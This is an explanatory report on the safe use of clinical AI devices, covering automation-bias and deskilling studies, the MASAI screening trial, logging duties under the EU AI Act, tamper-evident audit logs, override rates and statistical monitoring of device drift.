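Researchers usually cannot keep errors that rare in their experiments, because they would need thousands of readings. In a well-known experiment published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues told 27 radiologists that a new AI was suggesting a category for each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for rating suspicion of cancer. In fact, the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first 10 were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to Sánchez, inexperienced readers chose the right category for about 80% of the mammograms with a correct suggestion, but for only 20% of those with a wrong one. Very experienced readers' accuracy dropped from 82% to 46%.

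Those low figures are in effect the rates at which clinicians caught the device's errors. They are alarming but probably not typical of an ordinary clinic, because nearly a third of the suggestions in the main test were wrong, no patient depended on the answers, and choosing between neighbouring categories is often a matter of judgement.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested readers with and without a real product, an AI from the company Lunit. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided, then read the same cases with the AI six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader found 71% of these unaided but only 39% with the AI. At those rates, about 0.6 of the example device's 2 weekly misses would reach patients if clinicians read unaided,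 and about 1.2 if they read with the AI.

By contrast, on 14 healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it, so they don't appear to have followed it blindly. They may have become less willing to recall women in the second round, which would explain part of both results. All ten did the unaided round first, so the study cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of reading the cases a second time. The eye-tracking result fits with reduced attention, but the change was small. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it.

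*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, examined false alarms for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI had marked something. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. Experience seems to have protected these readers more than those in the 2023 experiment, but each group contributed only 30 readings.

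*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, provides the best evidence that wrong output causes the harm. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They worked through six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unchanged, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

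The physicians who were given errors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% in the other group, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). Only half of their cases contained errors, so if their scores on the rest were unaffected, the errors lowered scores on that half by about 28 points. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The course didn't fully protect these physicians from the errors, but whether it helped a little is unknown because the trial had no untrained group.

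### Can people lose the skill they need?

A clinician who is out of practice can miss a finding even when paying full attention. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced detection AI in late 2021 and then used it in some procedures but not others. The researchers compared only procedures done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 such procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

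Several other explanations are possible. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. He also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months. Zhou notes that the two groups of patients differed in sex and sedation. Adjusting for the measured differences did not remove the effect. Zhou also notes that the paper doesn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find, so the adjustment couldn't account for it.

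Budzyń and colleagues call their work "hypothesis-generating" in their reply to published letters. In one of these letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues suggest that doctors may move their effort from spotting growths to other parts of the examination. They consider this harmless so long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

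A later Norwegian trial found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
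| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. Their later figure of 36.3% isn't good evidence of lasting improvement, because the patients had changed and the difference from the first period almost disappeared after adjustment.

The Norwegian result weakens the case for skill loss but does not refute the Polish result. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any habit of relying on it could have faded. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors is also compatible with a real fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

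Other studies suggest no loss of skill, or even a gain. *Reply to Henry and East*, from a Japanese study team, reports that detection held up without AI, though it too advises caution. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better later performance among trainees who had learned with AI, but it covered only six endoscopists. Skill loss is not an established effect, but it is a reasonable worry for a hospital to test for.

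### The MASAI trial

The largest randomised test so far, the Swedish MASAI trial, found that AI improved mammography screening, even though wrong output can badly mislead experienced readers. The trial assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

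*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, including interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. Sánchez reports the earlier detection and workload results.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
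| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen-reading workload | 44% lower | – |

Most of the reduction in workload comes from the rule that decides whether an examination gets one reader or two. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. Each examination was therefore read an average of about 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 times instead of twice, a reduction of 45%.

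The interval cancers matter most for safety, because a screening programme can detect more cancers and still miss dangerous ones. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but chance could explain the difference. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. It did not measure breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble.

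MASAI and the experiments on automation bias are compatible. Taib and colleagues chose their cases so that the AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. Suppose that in practice an AI misses 10% of the cancers a reader could find, and that the reader's sensitivity for those falls by the same 32 points. That alone would lower her overall sensitivity by 3.2 points. But if the AI's marks raised her sensitivity for the other 90% by 4 points, her overall sensitivity would still rise. That average would not show that the patients whose cancers the AI missed were worse off.

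MASAI also kept one human reader for every examination. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of Norwegian screening data, found that the AI version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening but only 45% of the interval cancers. Under the MASAI rule, a single radiologist, who knew that the AI had rated them lower, would have read the remaining 13% and 55%. The overall results don't show how often such readers caught a cancer that the AI had underrated.

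### Which remedies work?

Clinicians who judge a case before seeing the AI's output can't rely on it for their first judgment, but they can still change their minds afterward. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays before seeing the AI's feedback. Their accuracy then rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). On those averages, the feedback would reduce overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong in more than about three-quarters of cases, so it was well worth having. It still introduced errors that the participants had not made alone.

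*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that compared showing clinicians an AI's opinion before and after they judged a case. Seventy US clinicians worked on written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, which compared their reasoning with its own. Clinicians who judged first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion. The group that saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, but chance could explain the 3-point difference between the groups' final scores. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher.

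That result doesn't resolve the question of safety, because the researchers planted no errors and a high score could come from following a good model closely. The AI's second opinion may not have been independent either, since transcripts suggested that it drew on the clinician's answer despite instructions to analyse the case by itself. Judging first does reliably provide a record of the clinician's own opinion, which makes it possible to see when an output changed it.

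There is better evidence for showing clinicians how uncertain the model is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

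The rating was the average judgement of three language models from different families, not ChatGPT's own confidence, so the physicians were getting a second opinion from other AIs. Those models may have found the planted errors easier to spot than natural ones, which they might share with ChatGPT. A green light on a shared error could make physicians more likely to miss it. The trial also can't separate the effect of the light from that of the general accuracy figure.

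Explanations of the AI's reasoning are a less reliable remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Another option is to adjust the device's threshold to miss fewer cases. Taib and colleagues recommend calibrating thresholds with missed cancers in mind, but more marks take longer to check. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median reading time in their study was 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more.

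Requiring clinicians to give reasons might make them think before they agree with the device. Sánchez favours recording why a clinician accepted or rejected an output, but treats this as a question for research, not a ready standard. The requirement could easily backfire if radiologists had to type a reason only when they disagreed, because agreeing would then be quicker and it would encourage the bias it was meant to reduce. A hospital could avoid this by also asking for a short reason on a random sample of agreements.

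The evidence for limiting workload is indirect. Vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads, and the rise in procedures is one of the main rival explanations for the Polish colonoscopy result. A hospital that gives each radiologist more images as soon as it buys a device may lose part of the benefit. Rotating reviewers could relieve boredom, but each new reviewer would be checking the same device, with the same blind spots. It would probably be more useful to rotate people between work with and without the AI, as van de Sande and colleagues propose, and to audit the two kinds of work separately. A department could plant errors to test whether any of these measures raises its catch rate.

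### Should someone review every output?

The case for full review is simplest for misses. If the example hospital's radiologists read only the 67 flagged images, they would catch none of the device's misses, and about 104 patients a year would go home or back to the ward with an unseen collapsed lung. If they read every image and caught 80% of the misses, that number would fall to about 21. Even a 50% catch rate would spare 52 patients.

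The argument against full review is the time it takes. Radiologists have to read 933 unflagged images a week to catch 1.6 misses, or about 580 images per miss. If each image took a minute, catching one miss would take nearly ten hours of a specialist's time. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports a 30% shortfall of clinical radiologists in the UK, forecast to reach 40% by 2028, so full review takes those hours away from other patients. It can also give false reassurance, because a tired reader who approves everything adds very little safety, regardless of who is accountable for a missed case.

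Selecting cases by score means accepting either more misses or more reading, as older mammography studies show. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* pooled research from 2019 to 2022 on how often AI scored a cancer below its threshold. With a low threshold, this happened in about 2 of every 10,000 examinations, but the AI wrongly flagged about 72% of examinations, so radiologists could have skipped little more than a quarter of the reading. With a high threshold, they could have skipped nearly 90%, but the AI would have missed about 12 cancers in 10,000 examinations. Adding a random tenth of the unflagged cases would protect few patients, since it would include only about 10 of the example hospital's 104 misses a year.

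The right choice depends on what else the reviewer would be doing and what care the patient would otherwise get. The example hospital should keep reading every image, because its radiologists already open each chest X-ray to look for pneumonia, tumours and broken ribs, and looking for a collapsed lung adds only seconds. The autonomous eye device wrongly gives an all-clear to 13 of every 100 patients with disease. These errors are easiest to accept where no specialist would have examined the patients, provided someone makes sure the other 87 are treated and everyone given an all-clear returns for the next test.

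## What should be logged when people accept or override an output?

The intervention log records each time a person accepts, changes, overrides or stops the device. It can cover every case, whereas planted errors test how often radiologists catch mistakes on only a few cases a week. The log is useful only if each entry contains enough to reconstruct what happened. Shojaei and colleagues give the example of a prostate scan that the AI clears but a clinician later sends to a radiologist because of new clinical information. The log should keep the original output, the decision to escalate and the reason.

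### One complete entry

In this example entry, the radiologist selects her own answer before she sees the device's output. The device has flagged the X-ray, and she rejects the flag.

| Field | Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 48,213 | Revealing missing entries |
| Times | First judgement 14:06:31, output shown 14:06:32, decision 14:06:58 | Checking whether she had time to look at the marked area |
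| Software | Version 2.3, threshold 0.60 | Matching the case to the right test results |
| Input | Image 7F3K, portable machine 4 | Finding the original X-ray |
| Input quality | Slightly underexposed, passed the automatic check | Separating poor images from a poor model |
| Output and confidence | Flag, suspicion score 0.71 | Seeing how close the case was to the threshold |
| What the user saw | Box over the upper right lung, no score | Judging what could have influenced her |
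| User | Radiologist R6 | Asking her about the case if necessary |
| First judgement | No collapsed lung | Seeing whether the output changed her mind |
| Action | Rejected the flag | Counting overrides |
| Reason | Skin fold | Telling the manufacturer what to fix |
| Later outcome | CT at 19:40, no collapsed lung | Finding out who was right |

The log needs separate fields for the device's output and what the user saw, because they can differ. If the viewer fails to load the box marking a finding, the radiologist may reject a flag whose location she never saw. Some software might also record an acceptance whenever a user closes an image, which would make a department that ignores the device appear to agree with it. The log therefore needs a separate value for outputs the user never opened.

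A device can flag a scan correctly but mark the wrong location. Shojaei and colleagues describe a possible trend in which the prostate system still classifies scans correctly, but its heatmap, the coloured overlay that marks the suspicious area, drifts away from the lesion. A log with only "accept" and "reject" options would not capture this error. The example device therefore needs a third option for a radiologist who agrees that a lung has collapsed but moves the box to the other side.

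The radiologist's first judgement, made before seeing the device's output, is easy to leave out of the log because the final report doesn't need it. In the study of AI feedback on X-rays, the researchers could measure the harm from wrong feedback only because participants had already answered once without it. A hospital that logs only final decisions cannot distinguish a radiologist who already agreed with the device from one who changed their answer to match it.

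Outcome data usually come from other departments. For the prostate system, Shojaei and colleagues suggest that urology and pathology report clinically significant disagreements with the AI. For a collapsed lung, the data could come from a CT scan, a later X-ray or the insertion of a chest drain.

The log also has to include the 933 images a week that the device doesn't flag. The device can fill in most of the fields for these automatically. A radiologist who finds a collapsed lung in an unflagged image has overridden the device, as has one who rejects a flag. If the hospital logs only flagged images, it won't know how many of the device's misses its radiologists catch.

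Changes to the device need their own log entries. When an update alters the thresholds, Shojaei and colleagues want the hospital to record who approved it, which checks they made and whether they added temporary safeguards.

### Extra records for generative devices

If the manufacturer adds a language model that writes a sentence about each flag, the radiologist will often edit the sentence instead of accepting or rejecting it. The log should keep both the draft and the final text. The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Changing "right" to "left" alters one word and may prevent a drain from being placed on the wrong side, while a complete rewrite may only improve the style.

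A generative model can answer the same input differently each time, so an investigator may not be able to reproduce a draft later. Each log entry must therefore contain the full output, the instructions and earlier conversation the model received, any documents it retrieved, and the settings that control randomness. It must also record the supplier's model version, because the device's own version number does not show whether the supplier has updated the model.

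For a device that acts through other software, the log should also list every action and every human approval, along with what the approver saw. Even that may not be enough, because, as *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues, many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised, rather than from a single bad output. For example, the add-on writes "see this patient immediately", the radiologist assumes that the ward has read the message, and the ward assumes that she will call. Every technical event in the log would look normal, but a field for who took charge of the message, and when, would show that nobody had.

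### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act will make some of this logging compulsory for high-risk AI in medical devices from August 2028. The first duty concerns design. The European Commission's *Article 12*, from its online edition of the Act, requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

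- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- the manufacturer's post-market monitoring
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act itemises minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. These systems must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. The Act has no equivalent list for medical devices, so it does not explicitly require a log to identify the radiologist who rejects a flag.

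In *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, Khan and Saeed (2026) read Article 12 more broadly. For medical AI, they list model versions, inputs, outputs, timestamps, user interactions, overrides and adverse events. This is sensible because a hospital could hardly monitor a device without most of these, but a manufacturer could argue for a shorter list. One well-designed log can serve all three purposes. According to *Record-Keeping*, aai-institute's engineering guide to the Act, logging each output and its circumstances helps engineers find the inputs that cause unwanted behaviour, detect drift and monitor operation.

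Article 19 of the EU AI Act (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires manufacturers to keep the automatic logs for a period appropriate to the device's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the retention period.

Six months will often be too short a time to keep logs. The example hospital needs 28 weeks, about two weeks more than the minimum, to measure sensitivity in patients with emphysema to within 5 percentage points. In breast screening, a cancer that the AI missed may not be found for two years, and a hospital that keeps its logs for six months will have deleted the entry by then. The technical documentation must be kept much longer, for ten years in the case that Shojaei and colleagues analyse. "Appropriate to the intended purpose"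 should therefore mean at least until the outcomes are known, plus enough time to analyse them.

Both articles also limit the duty to logs under the party's own control. If the example device runs on the manufacturer's servers, the hospital may hold no automatic logs, while the manufacturer never receives the radiologist's final report, so each would have half of the entry. The reason for an override is especially easy to lose. If the radiologist types it into the hospital's reporting system, the device has not generated it automatically, so the minimum period in the AI Act probably does not cover it. The purchase contract should specify who stores each field, for how long, and how the two halves are joined.

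The hospital also has to use what it records. Article 26 requires it to monitor the device according to the instructions for use. If it has reason to think that using the device as instructed may present a risk, it must inform the manufacturer or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, observes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often lack proof that these cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. A hospital could check both by picking a random X-ray from five months ago and asking the responsible person for the complete log entry.

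### The unfinished standards

Manufacturers who want more detail than the AI Act provides have only drafts to work from. Authorities presume that a system meets a requirement of the Act if it conforms to a harmonised standard, which is a European standard listed in the EU's Official Journal. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing updated in October 2026, reports that one such standard, on quality management, had come out that month and that the others were still in development.

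Two draft standards cover logging. The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), was open to a vote until 10 February 2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage. The first part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the European draft, covers logging and went out for comment in May. Smith explains that the international standard provides the technical foundation and the European one links it to the Act. The European draft therefore cannot be used on its own, and its required references include two further drafts, on risk management and quality management.

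CEN-CENELEC's draft has sections on choosing and reassessing which events to log, and on storage, retention, protection and privacy. It also groups events by the purposes in Article 12. But it applies to all sectors, so the manufacturer of a chest X-ray device will still have to decide whether to record the user's first judgement or the presence of a skin fold.

### Integrity, access and privacy

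After a patient is harmed, several people may have a motive to alter the log. Append-only storage prevents ordinary users from changing or deleting entries. If R6 clicked the wrong reason in entry 48,213, she adds a correction that refers to that entry, and both remain in the log. Outcomes are also added as later entries that include the original entry's number.

An administrator may still be able to get around that protection, and chained hashes make such tampering visible. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from data, and even a tiny change in the data gives a different code. Each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

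hash of entry n = H(contents of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

If somebody changes "rejected" to "accepted" in entry 48,213, the entry's hash no longer matches the one included in entry 48,214. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate every later hash. An administrator with full control could do that, or could delete the end of the log. The hospital should therefore send the latest hash to an outside party every day, so that anyone can compare the log with a hash the administrator cannot alter.

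The hash chain protects only what somebody has logged, and a false entry still gets a valid hash. To look for omissions, the hospital can compare the log with its image archive. If the archive received 1,000 chest X-rays in a week and the log has entries for only 960, somebody has to track down the 40 X-rays without entries.

Privacy law may later require the hospital to delete a patient's details, which would break a chain built directly on them. The hospital can instead store the details separately and put only their hash in the chain. However, the hash that remains after deletion can still reveal who the patient was. A ten-digit patient number, for example, has only ten billion possible values, so a computer can quickly hash each one until it finds a match. To prevent this, the hospital should add a long random value to the details before calculating the hash, and delete that value when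 it deletes the details.

Access to the log should depend on the user's role. The manufacturer needs the version, output, action, reason and outcome, but rarely the patient's name. The head of radiology needs totals for the department. A patient-safety investigator may need everything, including the key that links R6 to a person, and the hospital should log each use of that key. During an investigation, routine deletion of the relevant entries has to stop. Shojaei and colleagues also want radiology teams to preserve the scans, outputs and heatmaps, and to avoid local fixes until the investigation ends.

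### What an override rate can show

Of the example device's 67 weekly flags, 49 are false. Radiologists who judged every flag correctly would override 49 of 67, or 73%, so a high override rate is what the hospital should expect from this device. A recorded rate of 20% could mean that the radiologists have stopped checking, or that the device has improved and gives them less to reject. The following table shows five illustrative ten-week periods, each with 200 collapsed lungs:

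| Situation | Flags | Overrides | Rate | False flags accepted | Right flags rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual device, perfect users | 670 | 490 | 73% | 0 | 0 |
| Usual device, fallible users | 670 | 490 | 73% | 40 | 40 |
| Usual device, over-reliant users | 670 | 134 | 20% | 356 | 0 |
| Better device, perfect users | 225 | 45 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Worse device, over-reliant users | 225 | 45 | 20% | 60 | 0 |

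The first two rows have the same rate, but in the second the radiologists wrongly dismiss 40 patients with a collapsed lung. The number of flags helps to tell the other three rows apart. If the device still produces 670 flags and users accept 80% of them, they are reporting 536 collapsed lungs in a hospital that normally sees 200, so over-reliance is by far the most likely explanation. A fall to 225 flags could mean that the device has become better or worse. The better device still finds 180 of the 200 collapsed lungs and raises 45 false alarms, while the worse one finds 120 and raises 105. The hospital needs the patients' outcomes to tell which it has.

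Outcomes from ordinary care are more likely to reveal a wrongly accepted flag than a wrongly rejected one, because a patient whose flag the radiologist accepted will probably have more tests, while one whose flag she rejected may go home. The hospital can correct for this by having a second radiologist reread a random sample of scans from both groups without seeing the first decision.

A small sample of accepted flags can be very informative. In a sample of ten, the second radiologist would find about seven false flags in the third row, none in the fourth and about three in the fifth. Wrongly rejected flags are harder to find. They make up 8% of rejections in the second row, so a sample of 50 would contain about four, with roughly a 1% chance of containing none. The second radiologist can also misread the image, so a CT scan is better evidence where one exists.

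Experiments with known answers suggest how often clinicians reject false output. The rate was 39% in the mammography study by Taib and colleagues. In the smaller study of brain scans, it was 23% for inexperienced readers and 63% for very experienced ones. If the example hospital's radiologists rejected false flags at those three rates and accepted every right one, their logged override rates would be about 29%, 17% and 46%. An over-reliant department could therefore plausibly record a rate near 20%. But the tasks differ too much for these figures to serve as targets, and a false box on a chest X-ray may be easier to dismiss.

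Accepting a false output is not always over-reliance, since the mammography readers had often found the same images suspicious without the AI. A hospital can check for this in its own log using the first-judgement field. If a radiologist answered "collapsed lung" before the false flag appeared, the device at most confirmed her mistake. If radiologists change their answers from "no" to "yes" 36 times a week, the hospital has good reason to reread those images without waiting for outcomes.

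The hospital should calculate a separate override rate for unflagged images, because a combined rate would barely show whether radiologists are catching the device's misses. Radiologists who made no errors would override the 49 false alarms and 2 misses among the device's 1,000 weekly outputs, a combined rate of 5.1%. If they stopped catching misses, that rate would fall only to 4.9%.

### Extra work, surveillance and defensive entries

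Shojaei and colleagues, whose legal analysis did not measure override rates, expect documentation duties to increase the workload and raise concerns about liability. They suggest adding a few structured fields to the software that radiologists already use: the output, whether somebody overrode it and a brief reason. For the example device, a first judgement on 1,000 images at two seconds each takes 33 minutes a week. Giving a reason for each of the 67 flags at five seconds adds less than six minutes. Shared among ten radiologists, the total is about four minutes each. Asking for a reason on every flag also avoids making agreement the quicker choice. The time would be much harder to justify for a system that sends each doctor dozens of alerts a day, where a random sample of reasons would have to suffice.

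The second objection is that a record of every decision and its timing lets managers watch their staff. This is a fair concern, and Article 26 requires a hospital to inform the affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work. Individual override rates are also poor evidence of skill. Each radiologist sees about 67 flags in ten weeks, and two equally careful colleagues could easily differ by 10 percentage points through luck alone. The hospital can agree with its staff to report only departmental rates and to identify individuals only when investigating possible harm to a patient. It would then take longer to notice a radiologist who is struggling, but that seems acceptable because people who expect the log to count against them can easily make it useless.

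A radiologist who worries that a court may one day see the log could accept doubtful flags to be safe, or give "clinical judgement" as the reason for every override. If 30 of the week's 49 rejections give that reason, the manufacturer can't tell how many of those 30 involved skin folds. A short list of reasons that describe the image or the patient would help, because radiologists could choose one without having to defend themselves. The list could include "skin fold", "air pocket from emphysema", "drain already in place" and "image too poor to judge".

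Radiologists can also click carelessly when they choose a reason from a list, so the hospital should track how often the reason is blank or "other" and check a sample of the rest against the images. If a second radiologist sees a skin fold in 18 of 20 cases labeled "skin fold", the manufacturer can use the reasons. If she sees one in only 5, the radiologists are probably choosing whichever reason comes first on the list.

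## How does monitoring show that a device has got worse?

A device can get worse without anyone altering it when its patients, equipment or surroundings change. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues in which performance declined over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset from several fields. This is a good reason to check medical devices, though it doesn't predict how many of them will decline. *Sharp focus* (Harvey, 2026) warns that a decline can go unnoticed for months.

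In early 2025, ARPA-H's *PRECISE-AI*, the page of a US research programme, described clinicians' intuition as the main way of noticing that a model had declined. Intuition would probably fail with the example device. If the device's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, each radiologist would read an X-ray with a missed collapsed lung every two and a half weeks instead of every five, which few people would notice. (These figures, and all others for the example device, are illustrative.)

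### Inputs, outputs and accuracy

A hospital can monitor the device's inputs, its outputs, and how often those outputs are correct. Only the last directly measures error.

Inputs include the patients' ages, the share of X-rays from portable machines and the brightness of the images. A change in these inputs is a reason to test the device, but not proof that it has got worse. *The impact of updated imaging software* examined breast cancer models after an update to the ultrasound software that produced their images. Some models performed well on the new images and others did not.

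Outputs are just as easy to count. The example device flags 67 X-rays in an average week, and chance alone moves that number by about 8 either way (one standard deviation). If false alarms doubled from 49 to 98, the total would rise to 116, far outside the usual range. But if sensitivity fell to 80%, the device would flag 16 collapsed lungs instead of 18, and the total would fall from 67 to 65, a change too small to notice in the weekly count. The count can also change while the device works well. If the hospital opened a trauma unit and saw 40 collapsed lungs a week, flags would rise to about 84.

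In September 2025, FDA asked for public comment on practical ways to measure how AI-enabled medical devices perform in real use, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* reports that these included ways to detect changes in both input and output. Monitoring for such changes is cheap because it needs no reference standard, but a hospital that relied on it alone would miss the fall to 80%.

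### When the right answer is late or distorted

To measure accuracy, the hospital has to know which patients had the condition. A CT scan may confirm or rule out a collapsed lung the same day, but a cancer that a screening device missed may take two years to appear.

The people who supply the reference standard may also have seen the device's output. Suppose a hospital uses its radiologists' reports as the reference standard, and the radiologists at first catch 71% of the device's misses, the unaided rate in the mammography study by Taib and colleagues. The radiologists report 1.42 of the 2 weekly misses, so the device's measured sensitivity is 18 / 19.42, or 92.7%. Now suppose the device's true sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, and the radiologists' catch rate falls to 39%, the rate with AI in that study. They report 1.56 of the 4 weekly misses, and the measured sensitivity is 16 / 17.56,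 or 91.1%. Measured sensitivity falls by less than two points while true sensitivity falls by ten, because the radiologists now catch a smaller share of the device's misses.

When a device predicts future events, successful treatment can make a correct prediction look wrong. For example, a device that warns that a patient will deteriorate within a day might flag 100 patients, of whom 30 would deteriorate without extra care, and miss 10 others who will deteriorate. If doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 15 of the 30 deteriorations, those 15 correct warnings will look like false alarms.

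| | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 30 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 10 | 10 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 30 of 40 (75%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |

The predictions are as good as before and 15 patients are better off, but a monitoring team would see a decline in measured performance. If the manufacturer then retrained the model on these records, the model could learn that such patients are safe and stop flagging the people who most need treatment.

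The opposite distortion can make a device look more accurate than it is. For example, the second Epic sepsis model's alerts could prompt orders that then counted as evidence of sepsis. A hospital can reduce both distortions by recording what staff did after each flag and by scoring the device on signs that were present before treatment. Withholding some flags at random would give a clearer answer, but it is hard to justify once doctors believe that the flags help. The example device is less exposed to these distortions because treating a collapsed lung doesn't remove it from the X-ray that the device has already read.

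### Control charts

Even an unchanged device won't find exactly 90% of collapsed lungs every month. A control chart, which manufacturers first used in factories, shows how much variation to expect from chance. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, describes a proposal by Feng and colleagues to use such charts for medical AI. The hospital plots the measured sensitivity for each period and investigates any result outside these limits:

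limits = p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the expected sensitivity and n is the number of patients with the condition. The square root is the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation. In four weeks, 80 patients have a collapsed lung, so the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 80), or 3.35 percentage points, and the lower limit is about 80%. The upper limit is just over 100%, so only a fall can set off the alarm.

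If the true sensitivity drops to 80%, the device finds 64 of 80 collapsed lungs on average. The alarm goes off only at 63 or fewer, so the chart detects the drop in only 43% of such periods. On average, the hospital would wait about nine weeks for an alarm, and in that time the device would miss about 18 more collapsed lungs than it would have at 90%.

A limit at two standard errors is more sensitive:

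| Lower limit | Alarm if the device finds | False alarms at a true 90% | Chance of catching a fall to 80% in four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three standard errors | 63 or fewer of 80 | One in about 36 years | 43% |
| Two standard errors | 66 or fewer of 80 | One in about 3 years | 75% |

A limit of three standard errors makes sense where a false alarm stops a production line. In the hospital, a false alarm might take up an afternoon for a few people, so a limit of two seems better for a single chart. But if the hospital kept 20 separate charts for different findings and patient groups, it could expect about seven false alarms a year, and staff might begin to ignore them.

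### Cumulative sums

A control chart forgets the previous month each time a new one begins. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, carries the evidence forward from patient to patient:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + w(t))

S(t) is the score after patient t, and w(t) is the weight for the device's result on that patient. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, the weight is the natural log of the result's probability at 80% divided by its probability at 90%. A miss is twice as likely at 80%, so it adds ln(0.20 / 0.10), or 0.69. A correct flag is slightly less likely, so it adds ln(0.80 / 0.90), or −0.12. Dividing both by 0.12 and rounding gives whole numbers, so staff could keep the score on paper by adding 6 points for each miss and subtracting 1 for each collapsed lung found. The score never goes below zero, so a long run of correct results can't offset a later decline.

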